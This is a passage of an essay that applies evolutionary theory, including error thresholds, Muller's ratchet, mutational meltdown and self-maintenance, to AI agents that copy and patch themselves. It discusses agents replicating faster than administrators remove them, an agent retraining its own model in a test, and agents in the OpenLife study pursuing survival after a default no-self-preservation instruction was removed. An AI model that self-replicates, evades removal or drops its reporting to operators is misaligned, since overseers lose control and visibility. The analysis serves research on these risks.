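Wilke explains why people confuse crossing the error threshold with going extinct. Most work on Eigen's model holds the population size constant, which rules out extinction. Biologists call this soft selection, because only relative fitness matters. Under hard selection, a population shrinks if its members leave too few offspring. A limited supply of machines would impose something like soft selection on AI agents, while administrators who remove agents faster than they can copy themselves would impose hard selection.

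### What the threshold owes to the fitness landscape

A *fitness landscape* assigns a fitness to every possible sequence. The calculation above uses the simplest one, with a single peak at the best sequence and the same low fitness everywhere else. A sequence with one error is therefore no fitter than one with a hundred, so selection can't keep the population near the peak once the best sequence is lost.

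The threshold may disappear on a different fitness landscape. *Linear algebra of the permutation invariant Crow-Kimura model of prebiotic evolution* (2013) shows that if each additional mutation slows growth by the same amount, the population moves away from the best sequence gradually as the error rate rises. Selection still works at every step because a sequence with nine mutations grows faster than one with ten.

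The effect of lethal mutations is more controversial. Wilke argued that a landscape with lethal mutations has no error threshold, citing a mathematical proof by Wagner and Krall. Dead copies don't compete, so they can't crowd out the best sequence, and in an infinite population a few perfect copies always remain. Two years later, *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* replied that the population still stops clustering around the fittest type at an error rate far below that of random copying, whether or not some mutants are lethal.

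A small extension of Eigen's calculation supports the reply, at least when only some mutations are lethal. Suppose half of them are lethal and the other half put a sequence on the same level as its rivals. The rivals then compete less strongly, because they also lose copies to lethal mutations. The limit for the best sequence rises from 230 to about 460 symbols but doesn't disappear. If every mutation is lethal, the limit does disappear because the best sequence has no rivals, though it can still go extinct.

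A fitness landscape can also have several error thresholds. Bull and colleagues model a genome of 40 sites in which fitness drops in steps as mutations accumulate. As the mutation rate rises, the population first loses the best sequence and settles on a level where genomes have between 5 and 14 mutations. At a higher rate still, it moves to a level with 15 to 31. It never settles on the level with one to four mutations, although fitness is higher there, because that level spans so few mutations that copies too easily mutate out of it.

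### Survival of the flattest

That skipped level is an example of a more general effect. At high mutation rates, a type that multiplies slowly but tolerates mutations can beat one that multiplies fast but is easily damaged by them. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest" because the winner occupies a low, broad part of the fitness landscape and the loser a high, narrow peak.

For example, suppose a fast type makes 1.5 copies for every copy a slow type makes, and 80% of mutations harm the fast type but only 30% harm the slow one. With an average of 0.2 mutations per copy, the fast type leaves 1.28 undamaged copies to the slow type's 0.94. With an average of two, it leaves 0.30 to the slow type's 0.55. The slow type has the advantage above about 0.8 mutations per copy.

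Wilke and four colleagues tested the idea in 2001 with Avida, software that runs short self-copying programs and introduces random errors. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestral programs, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program that prevailed in the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then made those 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, and the slower program won in all 12 once the rate was high enough.

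This is probably the closest precedent for AI agents among the classic experiments, since Avida's organisms are programs that copy their own code. However, the experiment used the 12 pairs with the largest differences in speed, so it shows that the effect can happen but not how often it would. The errors were also random, unlike an agent's patches.

The effect can occur in small populations. Wilke describes a later study by Comas and colleagues of digital organisms with programs of 54 to 272 instructions. The more tolerant program consistently won at high mutation rates, even in populations of 250.

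*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) cites a 2007 experiment by Sanjuán and colleagues on two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. One population replicated faster, and the other coped better with mutations. The faster population outcompeted the other under ordinary conditions but lost when the researchers added chemicals that cause mutations.

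Harris also gives a formula for how much a narrow peak reduces a population's growth when fitness falls off smoothly in every direction. Suppose a sequence can vary in ten independent ways. A population on a peak about as wide as a typical mutation grows at 0.8% of the rate at the top. If the peak is ten times as wide, the population grows at 61% of that rate. A population on the broad peak could therefore outcompete one on the narrow peak even if the broad peak were about one-seventieth as high.

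### Driving viruses extinct with mutations

RNA viruses copy their genomes inaccurately, which led virologists to ask whether a drug could push them past the error threshold. Some drugs resemble a nucleotide closely enough that the virus builds them into its genome, where they cause errors in later rounds of copying. Killing a virus with extra mutations is called *lethal mutagenesis*.

Crotty, Cameron and Andino published a well-known test in 2001, using poliovirus and the antiviral drug ribavirin. At a dose that raised the number of mutations 9.7-fold, virus genomes lost 99.3% of their ability to infect cells after a single round of infection. The researchers presented this as direct evidence of an error catastrophe, the name biologists give to what happens beyond Eigen's threshold. (Leslie Orgel had used the phrase in 1963 for a different process, in which a cell's protein-making machinery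 makes faulty parts for itself.)

Evidence that mutagens can wipe out RNA viruses has since become extensive, according to *Potential Benefits of Sequential Inhibitor-Mutagen Treatments of RNA Virus Infections* (2009). *Lethal Mutagenesis of RNA Viruses and Approved Drugs with Antiviral Mutagenic Activity* reviewed the subject in 2022. It is much less clear that Eigen's threshold explains the extinctions. The poliovirus result fits the simpler extinction condition. If lethal mutations occur independently, a drop in infectivity to 0.7% corresponds to about five of them per genome, and the virus would then struggle to replace itself regardless of competition from other variants. To show an error catastrophe in Eigen's sense, researchers would have to see a fitter type give way to one that is less fit but more tolerant of mutation.

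Bull and colleagues made this objection in 2005, writing that no experiment had yet demonstrated an error threshold. Wilke called the term "at best a misnomer" for what the drugs do. In 2006, Summers and Litwin's *Examining the Theory of Error Catastrophe* criticised the model's basic assumptions and disputed that the virus experiments supported it. *Lethal mutagenesis of an RNA plant virus via lethal defection*, from 2018, still uses "lethal mutagenesis" and "error catastrophe" as synonyms. Lethal defection is another way for a virus to die out, in which defective genomes that can still multiply interfere with the functional ones.

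An experiment has also cast doubt on the extinction condition. In 2010 Springman, Bull and two colleagues grew phage T7, a DNA virus that infects bacteria, with a mutagen that caused about four non-lethal mutations per genome per generation, hundreds of times the normal rate. They expected fitness to fall substantially, but after 200 generations it had risen. If all four mutations had been harmful, the formula would have predicted a fitness of *e*⁻⁴, or about 2% of the maximum.

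The mutations had done damage, since an infected cell released 80% fewer viruses than before. But 28 mutations had become common in the population, presumably because they were useful, and they had more than made up for the damage. The formula treats *R*, the number of offspring of an undamaged parent, as fixed, but evolution changed it in the experiment. Bull and colleagues acknowledged the same gap in the models they described in 2005, which treat mutation only as a source of damage and not of improvements. This gap matters even more for AI agents that patch themselves.

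### How far the threshold applies to an agent

Eigen's formula assumes that every sequence has the same length, that errors occur independently at each symbol, and that one sequence is best. An agent's code and memory violate all three assumptions, while its weights mostly violate the last two.

An agent that saves notes and adds code to itself gets longer over time, though its weights normally stay the same size unless it switches to another model. If errors occur at a constant rate per symbol, doubling the length squares the chance of an exact copy, so a 90% chance becomes 81%. But length is a poor guide to risk in software, because one wrong character in a startup script can stop an agent from running, while errors across pages of old logs could have no effect.

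The assumption that errors are independent is even less realistic. A script that leaves out a folder loses thousands of symbols at once, and a patch changes several lines that are meant to work together. When an agent retrains its model, as happened in Irregular's test, almost every weight may change slightly, so few symbols would match the original even if the model behaved much as before. Random errors in individual symbols are also far rarer in digital copying with error checking than in RNA copying.

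We can therefore learn little about agents from the limit on length, but the condition behind it, *σQ* > 1, doesn't require independent errors. *Q* can be the share of copies made without a harmful change, whatever the cause. Suppose sound agents make twice as many copies as faulty ones. If 30% of their copies pick up a harmful patch, *σQ* is 1.4 and sound agents settle at 40% of the population. If 60% do, *σQ* is 0.8 and sound agents disappear.

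In this condition, *σ* measures only an advantage in leaving copies. If a function doesn't affect copying, as may be true of reporting to an operator, *σ* is 1. Any steady rate of harmful changes then keeps *σQ* below 1, so selection won't preserve the function.

There is also no single best agent, because many different programs do the same job equally well. A model whose weights have been rounded to save memory, for example, often works about as well as the original. Such harmless changes raise *Q*. Changes that crash the agent act like lethal mutations, since a crashed agent makes no copies and takes no machines from the others. In Eigen's terms, the most troublesome faults would be those that leave an agent working well enough to compete.

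The derivation also left out mutations back to the best sequence, which is reasonable for molecules but not for agents with access to their original files. Restoring from those files has the same effect as frequent back mutation. Bull and colleagues show that with any back mutation, the best type never vanishes completely, though the difference is negligible when back mutation is rare. In the 250-symbol example, if 5% of the copies the rivals make come from a clean stored version of the best sequence, that sequence remains at about 6% of the population instead of disappearing.

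Harris doubts that a model of random mutation suits AI systems that design their successors. DNA mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, while a redesigned AI may have little in common with its parent, and its descendants are unlikely to return to the old design. He therefore models the possible designs as a branching tree that a lineage can only descend. In this model, fitness can fall to zero. But if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" line of exact copies of itself, fitness converges on the highest value the lineage can reach. A locked line has a *Q* of 1, so it is no longer at risk of crossing Eigen's threshold.

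Finally, an agent usually keeps running after it has copied itself. When a bacterium divides, no separate parent remains, so if both daughters are faulty, the sound version is gone. *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox* assumes that RNA molecules survive being copied, and finds no extinction threshold like the one for bacteria in that case. Agents do get shut down, so they are less safe than those molecules. The agent described earlier, which adds 0.4 agents per interval on average and has a 20% risk of loss, needs at least half of its copies to be sound to keep the number of sound agents from shrinking. If nobody ever shut it down, it would keep running even if it made bad copies indefinitely.

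## Slow fault accumulation in small populations

Eigen's calculation assumes an unlimited population. In a small one, drift can remove a lineage's best version even when the error rate is well below his threshold. If nothing restores it, the second best can be lost too, and then the third.

### Muller's ratchet

The geneticist Hermann Muller described this process in 1964, while arguing that sexual reproduction has advantages. Joseph Felsenstein named it *Muller's ratchet* in 1974, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. It affects organisms that pass on their genome in one piece, as bacteria do when they divide.

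1. Sort the population into classes by number of faults. At the start, the least faulty class has none.
2. Some offspring of this class pick up a fault and drop into the next class. The rest replenish the class, helped by their higher fitness, so its size settles around some average.
3. The actual size varies by chance. If the average is small, a generation will eventually come in which no member leaves a fault-free copy.
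4. Everyone now has at least one fault. Offspring get all their parent's faults plus any new ones, so the fault-free class can't return. The class with one fault is now the best, and the process repeats from step 2.

Each such loss is a *click* of the ratchet. John Haigh worked out the mathematics in 1978, and Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2007), in *How often does the ratchet click?*, go through his model. It has *N* individuals. Each fault multiplies fitness by 1 − *s*, and each copying adds *U* new faults on average. Let *m* be the average number of faults per individual, with the faults spread as independent rare events would be (a Poisson distribution). Selection lowers the average to *m*(1 − *s*), and copying raises it by *U*. The two balance when *m* = *U/s*. The share of individuals with no faults is then *e*⁻ᵁᐟˢ, so the least faulty class has an average size of

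*n₀ = N e*⁻ᵁᐟˢ.

If about one copy in ten picks up a fault (*U* = 0.1) and each fault reduces fitness by 2% (*s* = 0.02), the average individual has five faults and 0.67% of the population has none. That share would last forever in an unlimited population. With *N* = 10,000 it amounts to about 67 individuals, and with *N* = 100 to fewer than one, so the fault-free class soon disappears.

Even 67 individuals are not enough to stop the ratchet. Nobody has found an exact formula for how often it clicks, but Etheridge and colleagues give a rule of thumb based on the quantity

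*γ = U / (s ln(NU)).*

Clicks are extremely rare if *γ* is below 0.5, fairly regular if it is between 0.5 and 1, and very frequent if it is above 1. With 10,000 individuals, *γ* is 0.72, and with 100 it is 2.2. By this rule, a population with these values of *U* and *s* would need about 220,000 members for the ratchet to practically stop.

The chain of a hundred agents, each of which starts one successor, is the extreme case. Its population is one, so there are no variants for selection to act on. At the same rates, the hundredth agent would have ten faults on average and about 82% of the first agent's fitness, provided that none of the faults stopped the copying.

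In Haigh's model, every fault does the same proportional damage. *Loss of least-loaded class in asexual populations due to drift and epistasis* (2008) finds that if faults make one another worse, the ratchet slows rapidly towards zero, because selection acts more strongly on each additional fault. Software faults could make one another more or less harmful. Losing a second backup is much worse than losing the first, but a second bug in a routine that already fails does no further harm.

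### Faults too small for selection

A mildly harmful mutation can also spread through a whole population by chance. Tomoko Ohta argued in 1973 that many mutations are *nearly neutral*, meaning that they do too little harm for selection to remove them reliably. The limit is roughly 1/*Nₑ*, where *Nₑ* is the *effective population size*. This is the size of an idealised population whose members all have equal prospects and in which chance is as strong as in the real one.

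The limit follows from how long drift takes, which is roughly *Nₑ* generations to spread a change through the whole population or eliminate it. Over that time, a disadvantage of *s* per generation adds up to about *Nₑs*. If *Nₑs* is much less than 1, drift spreads or eliminates the change before selection has much effect.

A formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura gives the probability that a fault will take over a population. In a population with an effective size of 1,000, a fault that reduces fitness by 0.01% is 90% as likely to take over as a change with no effect. A fault that reduces fitness by 0.1% is 31% as likely, and one that reduces it by 1% is only about one 24-millionth as likely. In a population of ten, however, the same 1% fault would be almost as likely to take over as a change with no effect.

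Michael Lynch used this limit in 2010 to explain why organisms still make copying errors. The mutation rate is inherited, since it depends on the genes for copying and repairing DNA. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection should favour ever more accurate copying. But as copying improves, each further improvement prevents fewer faults and brings a smaller advantage. Once that advantage falls below about 1/*Nₑ*, selection can't lower the mutation rate any further, a constraint Lynch called the *drift barrier*.

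The barrier depends on whether a population recombines its genes. Consider a gene variant that causes 0.001 extra faults per generation, each reducing fitness by 2%. In a sexual species, recombination soon separates the variant from the faults it has caused. According to *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*, Lynch estimated that the variant's disadvantage comes from only about one generation's worth of faults. In this example the disadvantage is 0.002%, which selection can act on only if the effective population is above about 50,000. In an asexual lineage, the variant stays with all the faults it causes and its disadvantage builds up to about 0.1%, so an effective population of 1,000 might be enough. An agent that copies itself whole, including a faulty copying script, is like an asexual lineage.

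Mutation rates vary about a thousandfold across species and are lower where effective populations are larger, as the drift barrier predicts. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* finds it less clear that the theory explains the differences among mammals, or even among vertebrates. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* offers evidence that organisms can copy their DNA more accurately than they do. In its experiment, asexual populations evolved lower mutation rates even though the researchers had deleted one of their DNA repair systems, evidently by improving elsewhere.

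Selection alone would therefore leave a small population of agents with mediocre copying and checking procedures. Deliberate improvements by an agent or engineer don't face the same barrier, because they don't have to outcompete other variants before being adopted.

### Mutational meltdown

The ratchet lowers fitness but may not shrink the population at first. Most organisms produce more offspring than their surroundings can support, so a somewhat damaged population can still fill the available space. In 1993 Lynch and his colleagues described *mutational meltdown*, which begins when that surplus runs out. The average parent then leaves fewer than one surviving offspring, and the population shrinks. In a smaller population the ratchet clicks faster and more kinds of fault escape selection, so fitness falls further and the population shrinks again.

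A population with a larger reproductive surplus can accumulate more faults before its numbers stop growing. A fish that can have 500 offspring per generation would reach that point after about 308 faults of 2% each. The agent in the earlier example adds 0.4 agents per interval on average and has a 20% risk of loss, so its numbers stop growing once its success rate has halved. If each fault lowers that rate by 2%, this takes only 35 faults.

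Unlike crossing Eigen's threshold, meltdown needs a small population. At the same mutation rate, a large enough population might never begin to decline. Researchers have produced the ratchet in the laboratory by repeatedly reducing populations to very small numbers. Chao reported a loss of fitness in an RNA virus in 1990, as did Andersson and Hughes in a bacterium in 1996. Zeyl and colleagues published evidence of meltdown in yeast in 2001. Researchers have also run experiments to look for this kind of collapse in language models that reproduce.

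### Asexual lineages that decayed and lineages that lasted

*Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of aphids, fits the theory well in some respects. Aphid mothers pass it on in small numbers, and the bacteria in different aphids have little chance to exchange genes. *Buchnera* has only about 600 genes, while its relative *E. coli* has more than 4,000. The genes it has lost include some that keep DNA copying accurate. Bacteria that live this way also have a larger number of harmful mutations in their remaining genes than their free-living relatives do.

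The gene loss is weaker evidence than it looks. The aphid provides much of what a free-living bacterium has to make for itself, so some genes probably disappeared because they were no longer useful. *Buchnera* has also lived in aphids for well over a hundred million years, so its decay hasn't led to extinction. In 2016, Traverse and Ochman measured how accurately it copies genes into RNA, the first step in making proteins. They found almost the same error rate as in *E. coli*, though they had expected a higher one because *Buchnera* has small populations.

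The Amazon molly is harder for the theory to explain. This small fish from Texas and Mexico has only daughters, which are clones of their mothers. Its eggs need sperm from a related species to start developing but normally discard the father's DNA. In *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet*, Loewe and Lamatsch (2008) calculated that the species would die out within a few thousand years at their best estimate of 0.4 harmful mutations per generation. They estimated that it is already between 40,000 and 100,000 years old.

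A larger population wouldn't have helped much. If each fault reduces fitness by 1%, Haigh's formula gives an average of 4 × 10⁻¹¹ fault-free individuals in a population of ten million fish. The mutation rate mattered far more. At 0.01 harmful mutations per generation, Loewe and Lamatsch could rule out extinction within the species' known age. At a rate of 0.5, predicted extinction came soonest when each fault reduced fitness by between about 0.5% and 5%, because selection removes most larger faults and smaller ones take longer to add up.

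*Gene conversion empowers natural selection in a clonal fish species* (Ricemeyer, Schaefer and colleagues, 2026) compares the molly's genome with those of its two parent species. The molly had accumulated mutations faster than either parent, but its genes were hardly more damaged. The paper attributes this to *gene conversion*, in which a cell overwrites a stretch of one chromosome with the matching stretch from its partner. If the partner has a sound version, the fault disappears. Overwritten stretches made up about 6% of each fish's genome.

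Gene conversion can also overwrite the sound version with the faulty one. Refractor's *This all-female fish species reproduces without sex by cloning itself* reports that researchers found gene conversion was 10.6 times more likely to undo a new mutation than to spread it. Ricemeyer told Refractor that the process is random and gives selection more versions to choose from. Part of the imbalance may therefore come from the deaths of fish in which gene conversion spread a fault.

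It is still unclear whether gene conversion is enough to explain the molly's survival. Kopčak and Hartfield (2026), in *High Levels of Mitotic Gene Conversion Are Needed*, modelled the process and found that it clears faults widely only at rates that seem higher than those measured in nature. It works best on faults whose harm is mostly masked by a sound version on the other chromosome. Loewe and Lamatsch earlier listed other possible protections, including occasional leakage of undamaged DNA from the fathers and new mutations that compensate for old ones.

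The canine transmissible tumour is a cancer that reproduces without sex and passes from dog to dog as living cells, usually during mating. All its cells descend from one dog that lived thousands of years ago. It has collected an enormous number of mutations and still spreads. This may be because a parasite living on a dog can probably do without many of the genes the dog needed, and because each tumour contains a great many cells. The tumour has also replaced its mitochondria, which supply cells with energy and have their own DNA, with those of its hosts several times.

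These survivors are exceptions. Genomic studies show that asexual lineages tend to accumulate more harmful mutations, according to *Using asexual vertebrates to study genome evolution and animal physiology*. *Mutation accumulation in a hybrid parthenogenetic vertebrate* reports this pattern in the lizard *A. tesselatus*, which, like the Amazon molly, arose from a cross between species. Some well-known survivors may also not be fully asexual. Bdelloid rotifers, tiny water animals that seem to have gone without sex for tens of millions of years, show signs of exchanging genes with one another.

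### What stops the ratchet

Four things can slow or stop the ratchet in organisms, and each has a rough counterpart in agents.

| | In organisms | In agents |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination | Sex, or taking up DNA from other cells | Merging code or weights from several agents |
| Back mutation | A chance change that reverses a fault | Reverting an edit |
| Beneficial mutation | A new advantage that makes up for old faults | A patch that works |
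| Large numbers | A best class too big to lose by chance | Many agents that each leave copies |

Recombination works because the members of a population usually have different faults. If one parent has a fault in gene A and the other in gene B, some of their offspring will have neither. A small amount of recombination can be enough. *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation* models a mostly asexual plant with a population of 1,000 and more than one harmful mutation per generation. Without recombination, the population loses its least faulty class of plants every 32 to 3,570 generations, depending on the formula and on how harmful the mutations are. With 6% recombination, it regains that class within one generation.

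Bacteria can get the same benefit by taking up pieces of DNA, even from dead cells. In the model from *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet*, medium-sized pieces work best, because a small piece will probably miss the fault and a large one will probably bring in new faults. With the values of *U* and *s* used above, the best size is about 16% of the genome.

By analogy, an agent with a broken login routine would do better to copy only that routine from another agent than to copy most of the other agent's code. It could also test the result before keeping it, which a bacterium can't. However, the copied routine may rely on files that the recipient has changed. Weights are harder to recombine than code. The usual way to merge two models is to average their weights, which dilutes each parent's faults instead of producing some offspring without them.

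An important limit for agents is that recombination can restore a sound version only if some member of the population still has one. After a click, every member has a fault, but usually not the same one. If a fault has spread to everyone, merging can't remove it. Recombination can also be too slow when faults are very mild and very common. *Reversions mask the contribution of adaptive evolution in microbiomes* describes simulations in which even a billion bacteria with a high rate of recombination kept losing fitness, because the sound versions had too small an advantage to spread before new faults arrived.

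Back mutations are rare in organisms because each has to hit exactly the right place. They become more common as faults accumulate and there are more to reverse, which can eventually stop the ratchet. An agent with a log of its edits can undo a bad one in a single step, provided it can tell which edit was bad and nothing later depends on it. Restoring an archived ancestor would undo all later edits at once.

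*Rare beneficial mutations can halt Muller's ratchet* (2011) argues that even a few beneficial mutations may be enough to stop the decline. These mutations maintain fitness but don't necessarily repair what was lost. An agent whose backup routine has failed might offset the loss in fitness with a patch that speeds up its copying, but it would still have no backups.

### How large a population of agents really is

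Thousands of running agents can behave like a very small population. One way to estimate the effective population size is from the chance that two randomly chosen agents have the same parent. Suppose ten of 5,000 running agents start all the agents of the next generation, in equal shares. Two new agents then have a one in ten chance of sharing a parent, as they would in a population of ten. Faults that reduce fitness by much less than 10% would spread or disappear almost entirely by chance.

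If all 5,000 agents come from a single parent, the effective size for that generation is one. They all inherit any fault the parent had, so none of them has a sound version to contribute to a merge. Differences will appear as the agents edit themselves, but these disappear if one agent becomes the parent of the next 5,000.

Short crashes can also greatly reduce a population's effective size, because over many generations it is close to the harmonic mean of each generation's size, which gives most weight to the smallest. If a lineage has 1,000 agents, all equally likely to be copied, for nine generations and administrators then remove all but ten for one generation, its effective size over the ten generations is about 92, although the average number of agents is 901.

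How the parent is chosen also matters. An operator who tests all 5,000 agents and copies only the best one selects very strongly for whatever the test measures. For a function the test leaves out, the choice is close to random. If 30% of the agents have a fault in that function and the fault doesn't affect test scores, there is a 30% chance that the whole next generation inherits it.

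## Self-maintenance and faulty repair machinery

An agent on its own can't rely on merging or selection to remove its faults, so it has to maintain itself. Living cells do this by constantly replacing their parts, correcting their DNA and breaking down damaged proteins. But the repair machinery is also made of parts that can fail, and faulty machinery can cause new faults.

### Systems that produce themselves

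In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined living things by their self-maintenance, which they called *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self-making". The computer scientist Steve Battle quotes their description of an autopoietic machine as "a network of processes of production (transformation and destruction) of components". The components must keep regenerating the network that produced them and form a boundary between the system and its surroundings. A cell qualifies because its chemistry makes both the enzymes that run the chemistry and the membrane that holds them together. A chemical explosion also feeds itself, but it does not qualify because it does not maintain such a network or a boundary.

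Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, stress that such a system is inherently unstable. Its parts break down, and it lasts only as long as it keeps replacing them, whereas a stone can outlast any cell without doing anything to maintain itself.

Maturana and Varela put self-maintenance before reproduction because a system has to exist as a distinct unit before it can reproduce. A mule is almost always sterile, so a definition of life that required reproduction would exclude it, even though it heals its wounds and renews its blood. By contrast, a computer can copy a file a million times, but the file takes no part in the copying and can't repair itself if a disk error damages it.

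*Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) describes a computer simulation of a minimal autopoietic system, in which particles move on a grid according to a few rules.

1. A catalyst turns two nearby particles of substrate, the raw material, into one link.
2. Links join into chains, and a chain can close into a ring.
3. Substrate can pass through a chain, but links and the catalyst can't.
4. Now and then a link decays back into two particles of substrate. If it was part of a ring, it leaves a gap.

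After a ring closes around the catalyst, substrate keeps coming in, the catalyst turns it into links, and the links collect inside. If a gap opens in the ring, a spare link will probably drift into it and join the chain. The ring can therefore outlast its links, although there is no specific rule for repairing it.

The published rules did not produce this result. McMullin (1997) compared the algorithm with the experiments in the original paper and found significant discrepancies. McMullin and Varela rebuilt the model in *Rediscovering computational autopoiesis* and discovered that the 1974 paper had left out a rule, which they found in the unpublished source code of an early version. The rule stops spare links from bonding with one another when they are next to an existing chain. Without it, the links inside the ring clump together and can't move to fill a gap, so a ring built from the published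 description can't repair itself properly.

### What repairs the repairer

The simulation also doesn't explain how a system could maintain its own catalyst, because the catalyst never wears out and nothing in the system makes it. A real cell has to replace its catalysts too, along with whatever makes the replacements.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had been working on this problem since the late 1950s. Suppose that metabolism, *f*, turns food *a* into products *b*. The enzymes that carry out *f* wear out, so a repair process *Φ* makes new ones from the products. But *Φ* wears out too. A second repair process could renew the first, but it would need a third, and so on without end. Rosen's solution was to have the products themselves renew the repair process:

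*f(a) = b*, *Φ(b) = f*, *b(f) = Φ*.

In the last step, *b* acts on *f* to produce *Φ*. This works mathematically if only one possible repair process turns *b* into *f*, because *b* and *f* then determine *Φ*. Rosen called such a system "closed to efficient causation", which means that the system itself makes every component that produces something in it. Food and energy can still come from outside.

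Cells seem to achieve this by using some components for several jobs. Ribosomes, which build proteins, contain proteins that earlier ribosomes built. Rosen went on to argue that no machine could be organised this way, but other theorists dispute that. A system with his kind of closure makes all its own parts, but not necessarily accurately.

### Agents that keep themselves running

An agent that restarts after crashes, reinstalls missing files and pays its own server bills maintains itself in an everyday sense, but answering Rosen's question soon requires looking outside the agent. A supervising program restarts the agent, and the operating system restarts the supervising program. If the computer breaks down, a technician has to replace it with one from a factory.

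*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies three conditions for autonomous agency to language models. The system has to produce or at least sustain itself, its norms have to come from what it needs to continue, and it has to be the source of its interactions with the environment. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. A language model fails the first because people and their tools maintain it, and the second because its training goals come from outside and nothing it does puts its existence at risk. It partly fails the third because it responds to prompts, although tools and memory can make an agent less dependent on them. In the paper's example, a nurse's care for a hospital patient serves the patient's needs but isn't the patient's own action.

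Whether a software agent counts as autonomous or alive depends on the standard used. *From Text to Life* (2024) notes that most agents built on language models are autonomous in a permissive sense, because they have some control over how they act. In *Computer Based Life*, Dorin (1996) treats chemical autopoiesis in physical space as necessary and sufficient for life, which seems to exclude software however well it maintains itself.

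*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a practical test. It ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each call to a language model used up part of an agent's budget, and an agent that ran out counted as dead. The agents wrote files describing who they were and how to act, and the system loaded these files at the start of each session. An agent could therefore rewrite the instructions for its next session.

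| What an OpenLife agent needed | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Self-description and rules for acting | The agent, partly on suggestions from background programs |
| Upkeep of its memory | Background programs |
| New skills and scripts | A background program, or humans if that could not build them |
| Accounts and repairs after failures | Humans |
| Money | Almost entirely the researchers |
| Language model | The companies that trained it |

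None of the agents earned enough to survive. They started with a fixed balance of $600, and from 9 May the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day to keep them running. In mid-June one agent sold a book of its essays for $5, the first income any of them had earned by itself. The aim of staying alive also came partly from the researchers, who had removed a default instruction not to pursue self-preservation and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". Masumori and colleagues therefore do not claim that the system has closure or is autopoietic.

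An agent's stored files also lack the instability that Bich and Arnellos consider essential. If an OpenLife agent runs out of money, its files stay unchanged and someone can restart it a month later, whereas a starved cell decays beyond repair much sooner.

An agent may be less vulnerable to faults if it lacks autopoiesis, the process by which a living system produces its own parts. A cell has to build its repair machinery with whatever machinery it already has, including the faulty parts. An agent can get a fresh operating system from a supplier whose work doesn't depend on the agent's state. It loses that protection for any part of its repair machinery that it writes or edits itself.

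### DNA repair and the second strand

Much of cells' accuracy comes from the structure of DNA, which has two strands. The nucleotide A always pairs with T, and C with G, so either strand is enough to reconstruct the other. To copy its DNA, a cell separates the strands and builds a new partner for each.

*Proofreading* takes place during copying. If the copying enzyme adds a nucleotide that doesn't fit the one opposite, the misfit slows it down, and it usually removes the nucleotide and tries again. *Mismatch repair* follows soon afterwards. Proteins search the new DNA for pairs that don't fit, cut out a piece of the new strand, and let a copying enzyme fill the gap from the old one. Textbooks usually give error rates of about this size:

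| Stage | Errors per nucleotide | Errors in 6 billion nucleotides, the DNA of one human cell |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing alone | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| After proofreading | 1 in 10 million | 600 |
| After mismatch repair | 1 in 10 billion | 0.6 |

Estimates of the final rate vary. *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis* gives one error in 100 million for DNA replication, which would leave about 60 errors in a human cell.

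*Excision repair* doesn't appear in the table because it repairs damage that arises between rounds of copying. Ultraviolet light can fuse neighbouring nucleotides, for example, and reactions with water strip thousands of bases a day from the DNA of a human cell. Base excision repair replaces a single damaged base, while nucleotide excision repair removes a longer stretch, about 30 nucleotides in humans. In both cases the cell fills the gap using the opposite strand as a template.

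This is restoration in the sense used here, because the intact strand serves as a stored reference. A few enzymes can directly reverse certain kinds of chemical damage, but most DNA repair needs the second strand. The repair machinery also has to identify which strand is right. In a mismatch, both nucleotides are undamaged, so it can identify the mistake only by knowing which strand is newer. The bacterium *E. coli* attaches chemical marks to its DNA, but not immediately after copying, so repair proteins can recognise the new strand by its missing marks. If they chose at random, they would make the error permanent half the time, and mismatch repair would reduce errors by a factor of two instead of a thousand. An agent that finds two different versions of a file, with no record of which came first, has the same problem as repair proteins without these marks.

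The reference lasts only until the next round of copying. If a mismatch survives until then, the wrong nucleotide gets a matching partner, and repair proteins can no longer detect the error in that copy.

A break through both strands is also harder to repair. If the cell has already copied that stretch of DNA, it can use the other copy as a guide. Otherwise it may join the broken ends, which makes the chromosome whole again but often loses or adds a few nucleotides.

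### Orgel's repair feedback

Proteins carry out all these repairs, but a protein has no second strand to copy a correction from. A cell usually breaks down a faulty protein and makes another from the gene. The gene is a good reference, but the cell reads it with ribosomes and enzymes, which contain proteins that can be faulty too.

Protein synthesis makes far more errors than DNA copying, about one per 10,000 amino acids according to *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis*. At that rate, roughly 4% of proteins with 400 amino acids contain at least one error. In *The Maintenance of the Accuracy of Protein Synthesis* (1963), the chemist Leslie Orgel asked what happens when such errors occur in the machinery that makes proteins. Faulty machinery makes more errors, some of which end up in the next set of machinery, and this repeats until the cell can no longer function. This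 is *repair feedback*, the loop in which faults in the repair machinery cause further faults in it. Unlike Eigen's threshold, it involves no competition between variants and can ruin a single cell even when its genes are undamaged.

Orgel's first version allowed no escape. As Harley (1979), in *Aging, Protein Synthesis, and Mistranslation in Cultured Human Cells*, explains, it made the increase in errors proportional to the errors already present, so they grew exponentially however weak the feedback was. In a one-page correction, Orgel (1970) separated the errors that sound machinery makes anyway from those that faulty machinery adds. If *e* is the present error rate, then

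*next e = r + a × e.*

Here *r* is the error rate of flawless machinery, and *a* measures the strength of the feedback. If *a* is 0.5, for example, an error rate of 1% in the machinery adds half a percentage point of errors to the next set. The error rate stops changing when *e = r + ae*, which gives

*e = r / (1 − a).*

This steady level exists only if *a* is below 1. The following figures start from flawless machinery with *r* = 0.001.

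| Generation | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.9 | *a* = 1.1 |
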